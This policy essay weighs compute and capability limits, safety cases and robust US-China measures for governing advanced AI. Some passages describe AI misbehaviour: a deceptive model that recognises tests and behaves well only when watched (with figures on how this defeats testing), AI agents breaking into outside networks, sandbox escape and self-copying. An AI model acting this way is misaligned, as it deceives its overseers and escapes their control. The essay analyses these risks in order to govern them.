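MIRI's draft treaty would use compute to limit which models can be built, banning training above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring above 10^22. The European Union's AI Act uses compute to identify models that need closer scrutiny. Developers may cross its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit, but the law then presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can add smaller models that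 it considers risky.

Inspectors can use a site's chips and the time available to calculate the most computation it could have done. In training, an H100 chip does very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a thousand of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. MIRI's draft allows at most sixteen outside a monitored facility. Sixteen would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, though they could reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days.

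Counting chips reveals few secrets about how a developer trains its models. Inspectors would look more closely at training runs between the two thresholds, but Scher and colleagues suggest restricting these runs to approved methods, for example from a whitelist. Since everyone would already have approved these methods, the closer inspections would also reveal few secrets.

Compute is a crude measure of danger, however. Nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system, so Scher and colleagues set their limit low and make exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. A low limit blocks some harmless models, and it also becomes more likely each year to let a dangerous one through as algorithms improve.

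### How better algorithms erode a compute limit

Suppose the leading developer stops at a treaty limit while a secret project keeps improving its algorithms. The project catches up once better algorithms have made up for its shortage of chips. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every h months, and the project has a share s of the leader's compute, this takes

h × log₂(1/s) months.

Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that h is about eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. A project with 10% of the leader's compute needs 3.3 halvings, so it catches up in a little over two years. A project with 1% needs 6.6 halvings, or about four and a half years.

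Newer estimates of how quickly the compute needed falls vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a factor of only about 1.6 a year if model size and the amount of data stay fixed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the factor at about 3.5, counting improvements that developers make after the main stage of training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts it at several times a year, possibly ten or more, but notes that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. The highest figure, about 60, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that reaches each level of ability with the least compute.

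| Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Catch-up time with 10% of the leader's compute | Catch-up time with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 18 months | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |
| 2.8 times (the 2024 estimate) | 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 3.5 times | 6.6 months | 1.8 years | 3.7 years |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60 times | 2 months | 7 months | 13 months |

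A secret project chasing a paused leader would be trying to match a level of capability that had already been reached. MIRI's figure measures this kind of catching up, so the fastest rate may be the most relevant. But all these rates come from years when developers were also buying far more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that growth in compute, about fourfold a year for notable models, may explain most of the apparent progress in algorithms. A summary of the paper, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the gains to innovations that help large training runs more than small ones. If so, a freeze on compute would slow algorithmic progress, and a small secret project would benefit less from whatever progress continued. Carlsmith also expects progress to slow during a pause, though he warns that AI systems doing AI research could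 speed it up.

Even a small share of missing chips could matter. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the plan's estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. If one project gathered the remaining 1.5%, it would catch up with a paused leader in about four years at the 2024 rate and in about one year at MIRI's rate.

Governments could lower the limits as algorithms improved, but they would then have to find ever smaller clusters of chips. A single H100 could do the work of today's 16-H100 cluster after 2.7 years at the 2024 rate, or after eight months at MIRI's rate. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) warns that compute limits would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett, who works at MIRI, thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions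 on research as well. If Epoch AI is right that most of the progress may come from better training data, those restrictions might have to cover data too.

Compute limits also work much better before anyone has built a dangerous model. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Peter Barnett points out that a few are enough to run it. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so a government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that no copy remained. Letting a model reason for longer can also make it more capable without further training, although this may require enough chips for inspectors to notice.

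### Thresholds based on ability

A limit on tested ability doesn't erode in this way. A model that can help someone make a pandemic virus exceeds the limit however little it cost to train. Companies already set themselves thresholds like this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it deploys a model that reaches a "High" threshold. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

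The main weakness of an ability limit is that developers may not know a model has crossed the limit until they have trained it. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, written for developers behind the frontier, addresses this by having them forecast how much compute it would take to cross a threshold. It also sets the thresholds cautiously, because simple tests measure dangerous skills only approximately. Enforcing an ability limit in advance therefore depends partly on measuring compute, so it has some of the same problems as a compute limit.

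Rival countries would also have to agree on the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed American framework for frontier AI because there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The framework would have a government centre develop these methods later with the companies it is meant to measure. Two countries that distrust each other would probably find it harder to agree on tests than a government would with its own companies.

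On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company wants to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Inspectors could calculate the score with little computing power on text the developer had never seen. But it is too general to reveal particular dangers, because two models could predict ordinary text equally well even if one had been trained much more in hacking.

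Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that broke it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair for now, since a limit can't stop anyone if it has no set level and nobody to check compliance.

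### What a safety case has to show

In a safety case, a developer sets out its reasons and evidence for thinking a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the usual process, which the nuclear industry already follows. The developer writes the case before a major decision, an independent reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide.

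Suppose a company wants to let its staff use a new model and has to show that the model won't cause a catastrophe. It could argue that the model is too weak to cause one, that the company's safeguards would prevent one, or that the model wouldn't try to cause one. Only the last argument requires the model to be aligned. The first amounts to a capability limit on one system, and reviewers can test the second by attacking the safeguards.

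In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be difficult to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI ability brings new and complex behaviour. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards that a safety case could cite. The company confines models to sandboxes (closed test environments) during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and guards against misuse and misalignment after release. Outside reviewers could check the sandboxes by trying to break out of them.

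It is much harder to check that a model wouldn't try to cause harm. Suppose a deceptive model would misbehave in one situation in a thousand if it thought nobody was testing it. A thousand tests that it couldn't recognise as tests would have a 63% chance of catching it. If it recognised 99% of the tests and behaved perfectly in those, the same thousand tests would have only a 1% chance of catching it. If reviewers initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model was deceptive, a pass should lower their estimate to about 8% in the first case, but only to 19.8% in the second.

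Frontier models can often recognise when they are being tested, so reviewers need evidence beyond test results. They could examine a model's internal workings, watch it do real work, or check whether the developer's methods find faults that researchers have planted in other models. All of this requires much more access than testing the model does. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes might have that access inside a single company, but rival countries would be far more reluctant to grant it to each other.

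### Approving further development between rivals

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about safety cases within one country. Several companies could keep competing, and the regulator that judged their safety cases could take precautions to stop its staff from passing one company's secrets to another.

Rival countries are unlikely to trust such precautions, because an inspector who learns enough to judge whether a system is safe may also learn how to build it. Suppose a secret Chinese project has 1% of the leader's compute and learns from the inspection of an American system how to cut the compute it needs tenfold. At the 2024 rate of progress, it would catch up in 2.2 years instead of 4.4, which would shorten the time the agreement was meant to provide.

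Countries could avoid the problem by keeping no research secrets. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, outsiders could even run the same experiments as a company's own researchers under Plan A. Carlsmith expects the leading country's security agencies to find this very hard to accept, because the country would give away its lead in algorithms and couldn't get it back if the agreement collapsed. The loss would be smaller if spies were going to steal the algorithms anyway.

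Each country could instead judge its own companies' safety cases, as it would under Plan A, where transparency would let other countries check the decisions. Without transparency, countries would have to take a rival's word that a system was safe. Even with transparency, they might disagree, and one of Plan A's authors accepts that they would have to muddle through case by case.

Carlsmith also hopes that AI could help with verification. An AI inspector might examine a rival's model inside a sealed building, report only whether the model passed, and then be erased. This would protect the rival's secrets, but both countries would have to trust the inspector, and they may have trouble certifying it if they can't certify each other's models.

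Safety research is easier to handle because, as Carlsmith notes, developers don't all have to share it if each has to present a good safety case. Sharing it would still help, because a method that makes one developer's system safer could also work for others.

### Which basis suits each level of difficulty

The case for each kind of rule depends on how many systems are safe and how well reviewers can tell which ones are. Suppose developers propose 100 systems, all above a capability limit. Reviewers approve 90% of the safe ones, but they wrongly approve more of the dangerous ones when alignment is harder. The figures in the table are invented.

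| | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems, all of which the limit blocks | 95 | 60 | 5 |
| Dangerous systems, all of which the limit blocks | 5 | 40 | 95 |
| Share of dangerous systems that reviewers approve | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Total number of systems they approve | 86 | 58 | 52 |
| Share of approved systems that are dangerous | 0.3% | 7% | 91% |

If alignment is easy, the capability limit blocks 95 safe systems to stop five dangerous ones, while certification takes few resources and makes few mistakes. If alignment is hard, most of the systems that pass certification are dangerous, and certifying them makes matters worse by reassuring people. Governments could still trust a safety case showing that a system was too weak to do serious harm, but not one that relied on the system being aligned. For more capable systems, a limit is the only option left, and governments have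 to update it as algorithms improve.

OpenAI's argument for limits applies even if alignment is easy. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes its warning that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". An aligned system would pursue what its developers intended, but if they couldn't follow its reasoning, they might approve whatever it suggested and fail to notice that their instructions were mistaken. A certificate of alignment would not prevent this, or stop an owner from using the system to seize power. To cover these dangers, a safety case would also have to consider who controls the system and whether people can understand what it is doing.

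In the moderate case, a permanent limit blocks many useful systems, but 7% is a high failure rate if a single failure could be catastrophic. The natural compromise is a limit that governments raise each time reviewers accept a safety case. Carlsmith prefers something close to this over an open-ended halt.

### Testing a limit that lifts

Suppose the United States and China freeze training compute at its present level. They will allow a tenfold increase whenever reviewers from both countries accept a safety case for the next system. An American company applies first, and the reviewers think there is a 20% chance that its system would be dangerous. They catch 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly reject 10% of safe ones. If they approve the system, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 5%.

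That is a large improvement for one step, but the company will want to take more. After five approvals with the same odds, the chance that at least one system was dangerous is about 24%. To keep that chance below 5%, the reviewers would have to catch about 96% of dangerous systems each time. They would also have to improve as the systems do, because more capable systems may be better at deceiving them.

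The reviewers have limited time because a secret project could catch up while they work. If each step takes six months, five steps take two and a half years. A secret project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need about four years to reach the starting level at the 2024 rate of algorithmic progress, but only about one year at MIRI's rate. If such a project were catching up, the reviewers could be under pressure to accept weaker evidence for more capable systems.

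The early steps could require companies to reveal fewer secrets. If the safety case relies on containment, Chinese reviewers can try to break out of the sandbox, or ask the company to plant harmful actions and see whether its monitors detect them. Neither test requires the reviewers to know how the company trained the model. Once a system is too capable to contain reliably, its safety case has to rely on alignment, and the reviewers may need to see the training methods. Each step would therefore tend to require better evidence and more trust between the two countries than the last.

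The scheme's great advantage is that the countries don't have to agree in advance about how hard alignment is. If it is easy, competent reviewers will approve nearly every system, and the main drawback will be some delay. If it is very hard, they will stop approving systems and the limit will become a halt. This works only if the reviewers can recognise when they don't know enough. If alignment is hard but looks easy until late, they might confidently approve several systems before approving one that nobody can stop.

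They would also need to be honest. If both countries must approve every step, China could reject a safe American system to gain time to catch up. The United States could reject China's next application in return, but this threat is weak while China is behind and has less need for permission to advance. Giving both countries access to each approved system would remove much of China's reason to refuse, but the United States would lose the lead it was trying to protect by keeping its methods secret.

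## Measures worth adopting however hard alignment is

A limit that rises as reviewers approve new systems lets countries act before they agree about alignment, but they have to trust each other's reviewers. Some measures need much less trust. In this section, a measure is robust if its expected benefits outweigh its drawbacks whether alignment is easy, moderate or hard.

A robust measure is worth adopting however hard alignment is, which is a stricter standard than being good on average. Suppose a measure gains 10 if alignment is hard and loses 1 if it is easy. Someone who thinks both are equally likely should support it, but someone who is sure that alignment is easy should not. Both should support a robust measure, though perhaps for different reasons.

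### Keeping a choice open

Some measures do little by themselves but let people make a better choice later, when they know more. Economists call this benefit option value.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 70% chance that alignment is easy and a 30% chance that it is hard. Suppose also that a global halt would lose 10 points if alignment is easy and gain 20 if it is hard, where one point is as valuable as cutting the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Halting today would then lose one point on average (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10).

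Now suppose the government can prepare for a halt at a loss of one point. Suppose also that it will learn in two years how hard alignment is, and that nobody will build a dangerous system before then. By halting only if alignment turns out to be hard, it gains six points on average, or five after subtracting the loss from preparing. Preparing is better than either halting now or doing nothing.

Poor evidence makes the preparations less valuable. If the government notices hard alignment only half the time, and halts by mistake in 10% of cases where alignment is easy, preparing gains 1.3 points. If warning signs are equally common whether alignment is hard or easy, the government learns nothing from them and preparing loses a point. This could happen if hard alignment looks easy until late.

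The preparations aren't robust in this example because they are worth nothing if alignment is easy. They would need some other use to pass the test. The table applies the test to seven measures.

| Measure | Easy | Moderate | Hard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel between states | Stops an accident or crime from looking like an attack | Also spreads lessons from failures | Gives some warning, though perhaps too late | Robust |
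| Disclosure of internal capabilities | Exposes bids for power, but may alarm rivals | Makes a slowdown easier to keep | Shows when to stop | Robust within a country, uncertain between rivals |
| Protection of model weights | Keeps obedient AI from criminals and rivals | Preserves a lead that a careful developer could spend on safety | Keeps dangerous systems from spreading | Robust |
| Verification research | Helps with agreements on weapons and misuse | Makes a slowdown possible | Makes a halt possible | Robust, mostly through option value |
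| Joint safety research | Small gain | Large gain | Small gain, and possible false comfort | Robust if it gives away little |
| Human control of nuclear launches | Prevents some mistaken launches | Same | Same, and keeps misaligned AI away from the weapons | Robust, but a small gain |
| Capacity to halt on demand | Little use, and open to abuse | Valuable | Essential | Keeps a choice open; only parts are robust |

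### Incident channels

Suppose AI agents that an American company is testing break into a Chinese power company, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese officials would see an attack from American servers and wouldn't know whether anybody had ordered it. A quick, believable explanation could prevent retaliation. A channel for such explanations would be useful even if AI always obeyed, because officials could mistake a criminal's attack for a government's.

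A communication channel between governments can be worth having even if it rarely matters. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an AI incident that one government might mistake for an attack, and a 5% chance that such a mistake leads to a war that kills ten million people. A channel that halved the chance of the mistake leading to war would save 5,000 lives a year on average and cost little more than the salaries of its staff.

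The United States and China have begun to build an incident channel. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first round took place in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Later that month the two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel.

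*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese written statements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one uses "AI" where the American one uses "super intelligence".

Neither statement settles how the channel would work. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. By 17 November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without agreed rules, officials would have to decide during a crisis whether to admit an embarrassing failure that might also reveal how capable their country's AI is. They would probably often wait too long. A short list of incidents that each side must report, such as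 any AI system escaping its test environment into a foreign network, would make the channel much more useful.

The AI communication channel between the US and China shows that leaders can cooperate without sharing a view of the danger. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi was more measured and said the technology must develop under human control. But the channel requires neither leader to give up anything. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

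### What the two governments put in writing

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out American hopes for the next summit, in Shenzhen. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met on 19 November, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish minimum guardrails and had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

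The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

| Commitment | When | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | September | Written statements from both governments |
| Channel for AI incidents | September | Written statements from both governments |
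| Better crisis communication between the two militaries | September | Promise to sign a memorandum, in a Chinese statement |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | November | Bessent's expectation, in a speech |
| Minimum guardrails | November | Reported agreement, without details |
| Human involvement in military decisions | November | Bessent's account, in a television interview |

The memorandum would cover military crises in general. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details. Preventing the misuse of AI matters however hard alignment is, and in China's account of the September talks, Xi told Trump that the two countries could do this jointly (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

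The United Nations has mostly produced warnings and declarations. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) lists several from one week in September. A UN-backed scientific panel said current safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

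The panel may be more useful than the declarations. Waiting helps a government only if it learns something in the meantime, and most governments have no frontier AI company to learn from. An assessment that neither the US nor China controls could help them notice that alignment is harder than it looked, provided the companies give the panel enough information.

### Human control of weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that an official Chinese summary of the meeting echoed the American statement. Earlier that year, 60 of the 100 countries at a summit in Seoul had adopted a similar non-binding pledge, but China did not sign it, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*.

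The agreement between Biden and Xi not to give AI control over nuclear weapons is worth having however hard alignment is, mainly because it required almost nothing of either country. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it did not arise from concern that either country was about to give AI such control (The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024)). It may therefore have changed nothing at first, but it could matter later if a general proposes automating launches and a president has to explain why the country is breaking its word.

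The 2026 understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons, and its meaning is much less clear. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the promise will work. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour is involved in every decision, even with only 36 seconds for each.

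A strict rule would disadvantage whichever army had the faster AI, and might occasionally lead to deaths that a machine would have avoided by choosing more carefully than a tired officer. Nobody can compare the wider promise's benefits with its drawbacks until the governments say what it forbids, so it is not yet a robust measure.

### Protecting weights and disclosing capabilities

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the system without paying to train it. If alignment is easy, the stolen system will obey the thief. If alignment is moderately hard, theft could eliminate the lead that a careful developer had planned to use for safety work. If it is very hard, a stolen copy of a dangerous system could undermine a halt in development. Good security can also make it harder for a misaligned system to copy itself to outside computers.

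One careless company can undo much of the others' work on security. If four companies with similar models each have a 10% chance of losing their weights this year, the chance that at least one does is 34%. If three of them cut their own risk to 1%, it is still about 13%, and it falls to 4% only when the last company does the same. This is a good reason for a legal minimum security standard. A country can adopt one by itself and benefit whatever its rivals do. However, security cannot protect models that developers choose to publish.

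Better security might, however, remove a restraint on the AI race. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, discusses a world in which countries hold back their AI because each could sabotage the others' projects. This requires security strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for governments to see and sabotage one another's work. But that restraint would already be dangerously unstable, and leaving frontier models open to theft is a poor way to preserve it.

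Security also helps a company keep exclusive access to its most powerful systems, which could make a coup easier. Disclosure is a better remedy for this than leaving the systems easy to steal. A government can't regulate systems it doesn't know exist, so companies should tell it what their internal models can do, and embedded evaluators could check those reports. Disclosure is useful however hard alignment is, although a government that wanted to abuse AI would also learn which company to take over.

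Disclosure between rivals is harder to judge. Hidden progress can weaken an agreement to hold back, as Fudenberg and Koh's model shows, but openness can frighten a rival. In the earlier example of two rival countries, sabotage was worthwhile once a country put its chance of being dominated above 12.5%. A disclosure that lowered this estimate from 30% to 10% would prevent an attack, but one that raised it from 10% to 30% could cause one. Rivals should probably disclose capabilities as part of an agreement that also limits how far ahead either can get.

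### Verification and safety research

Research on verification is useful only if countries later want an agreement, so most of its benefit lies in keeping that option open. But they may want one for reasons unrelated to alignment, such as preventing either side from gaining a decisive military lead. The research also has to start early. If inspectors' tools take three years to develop and install, and the first convincing warning comes one year before a dangerous system, governments that wait for the warning won't have the tools until two years after the system arrives.

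Carlsmith mentions several ideas from Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute. Chips could report their location, connect only to other approved chips, or count the computation they use to run models. They could also provide evidence of what training they had performed. People who fear surveillance should prefer these tools to inspectors who read what users type.

Joint safety research is worth adopting however hard alignment is, provided it avoids methods that would help a rival build more capable AI. Safe subjects might include how to contain a system during testing, or how to tell whether a model has detected that it is being tested. Researchers could study both on small public models. Research on training methods is riskier, because training on human feedback made chatbots more useful as well as better behaved. Sharing tests also has a drawback, because a developer can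 train a model to pass them. Each country should therefore keep some of its tests secret.

The gains are largest if alignment is moderately hard. Carlsmith thinks that learning how to make AI safe is well worth serious effort even for people who expect alignment to be difficult, though a pessimist might think such research will achieve almost nothing and prefer to put all the effort into restraint. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would be a modest start. Governments could also build on public work, such as the UK AI Security Institute's December report on how people are losing ways to monitor AI agents.

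### The Off Switch

Barnett and Scher propose that countries build an Off Switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt frontier AI on demand. Governments would have to know where the chips are, have the legal power to stop work on them, and be able to check that other countries had stopped too. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes" and thinks the case for it is quite strong.

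Barnett and Scher think it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to be able to stop AI development if it decides to. They argue that even people who doubt the danger of misalignment should want the switch, because the ability to monitor AI and restrict it would also help against terrorism and conflict between states. They compare four possible futures:

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
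|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch, followed by a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American government project to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much like today's | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rivals holding each other back by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, and the first row covers the switch and the halt together. A switch that nobody used would leave the risk of losing control about as high as before. Barnett and Scher also admit that an Off Switch would be difficult to build. They rate its risk of a lasting bad regime as medium, which is no better than their rating for light regulation.

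Someone who thinks alignment is easy could object that the risk of abuse isn't worth taking. If monitoring and central control added a two-point risk to the earlier example, preparing for a halt would still gain three points with perfect evidence but would lose 0.7 with the poorer evidence. The optimist might also suspect that people who build a switch expecting to need it will be too eager to use it. That suspicion is reasonable, since Barnett and Scher openly favour an eventual halt.

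Carlsmith answers that if humanity could survive only by slowing down, people who reject restraint in every circumstance would in effect be saying that "our plan is to die". This is a strong reply, but only to people who think such a situation is realistic. Carlsmith says he is not trying to answer those who dismiss loss of control altogether.

Much of the disagreement disappears if governments build the off switch in parts. A register of large data centres and a plan for AI emergencies are cheap, and would help governments respond to a cyberattack or the theft of a model. A law that let a court stop a dangerous training run would be useful against a company attempting a coup. These measures are worth having however hard alignment is. The case for giving one authority the power to disable chips worldwide does depend on that difficulty, because whoever captured or hacked the authority could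 shut down a rival's economy. Requiring several governments to approve each use would reduce that danger, but any one of them could then block a halt.

### Whether small steps get in the way of large ones

Pessimists have the opposite worry, that modest measures will make people feel safe. Aguirre welcomed September's calls for cooperation but said the situation needed practical solutions. He wants every country to license AI companies, hold their executives criminally liable for serious harm, and stop AI systems from improving themselves.

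Suppose alignment is hard and the risk of catastrophe is 60%. Small measures would cut it to 57%, while a strong agreement, which has a 20% chance of happening, would cut it to 30%. The total risk is then 54% without the small measures and about 52% with them. If the small measures made governments complacent and lowered the chance of a strong agreement to 10%, the total risk would be slightly over 54%. If they built trust and raised that chance to 30%, the total risk would be about 49%. In this example, small measures raise the total risk only if they nearly halve the chance of a strong agreement.

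The history of nuclear arms control gives some support to each side. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. In August they signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones, so the hotline hadn't prevented a larger step. But the treaty removed most of the radioactive fallout that had frightened the public, and the two countries carried out more tests after it than before. States did not finish negotiating a ban on all tests until 1996.

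A small step is probably most likely to displace a larger one when it hides the problem. Joint testing could do this if governments assumed that any model that passed was safe. A vague promise that humans will stay involved could do it too. Securing model weights and researching verification make a larger step easier, because a strong agreement would need both. A channel for reporting incidents can also help by giving leaders evidence of failures they might otherwise never hear about.

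The objections are therefore weakest against protecting model weights, preparing to verify agreements and reporting incidents. Disclosure to a country's own government, a data centre register, emergency plans and the nuclear pledge are also worth adopting despite the objections, though the pledge achieves less. Joint safety research is worth adopting if nobody mistakes it for proof of safety. People who are unsure about alignment and expect useful warning, or who already want a halt, have good reason to build a complete Off Switch, but confident optimists have good reason to refuse it.

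Competition between the United States and China need not prevent them from adopting the robust measures. The United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China the same week as the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If American officials believe that, they have more reason to make the incident channel work. AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could agree there on which incidents to report without agreeing on anything about alignment.
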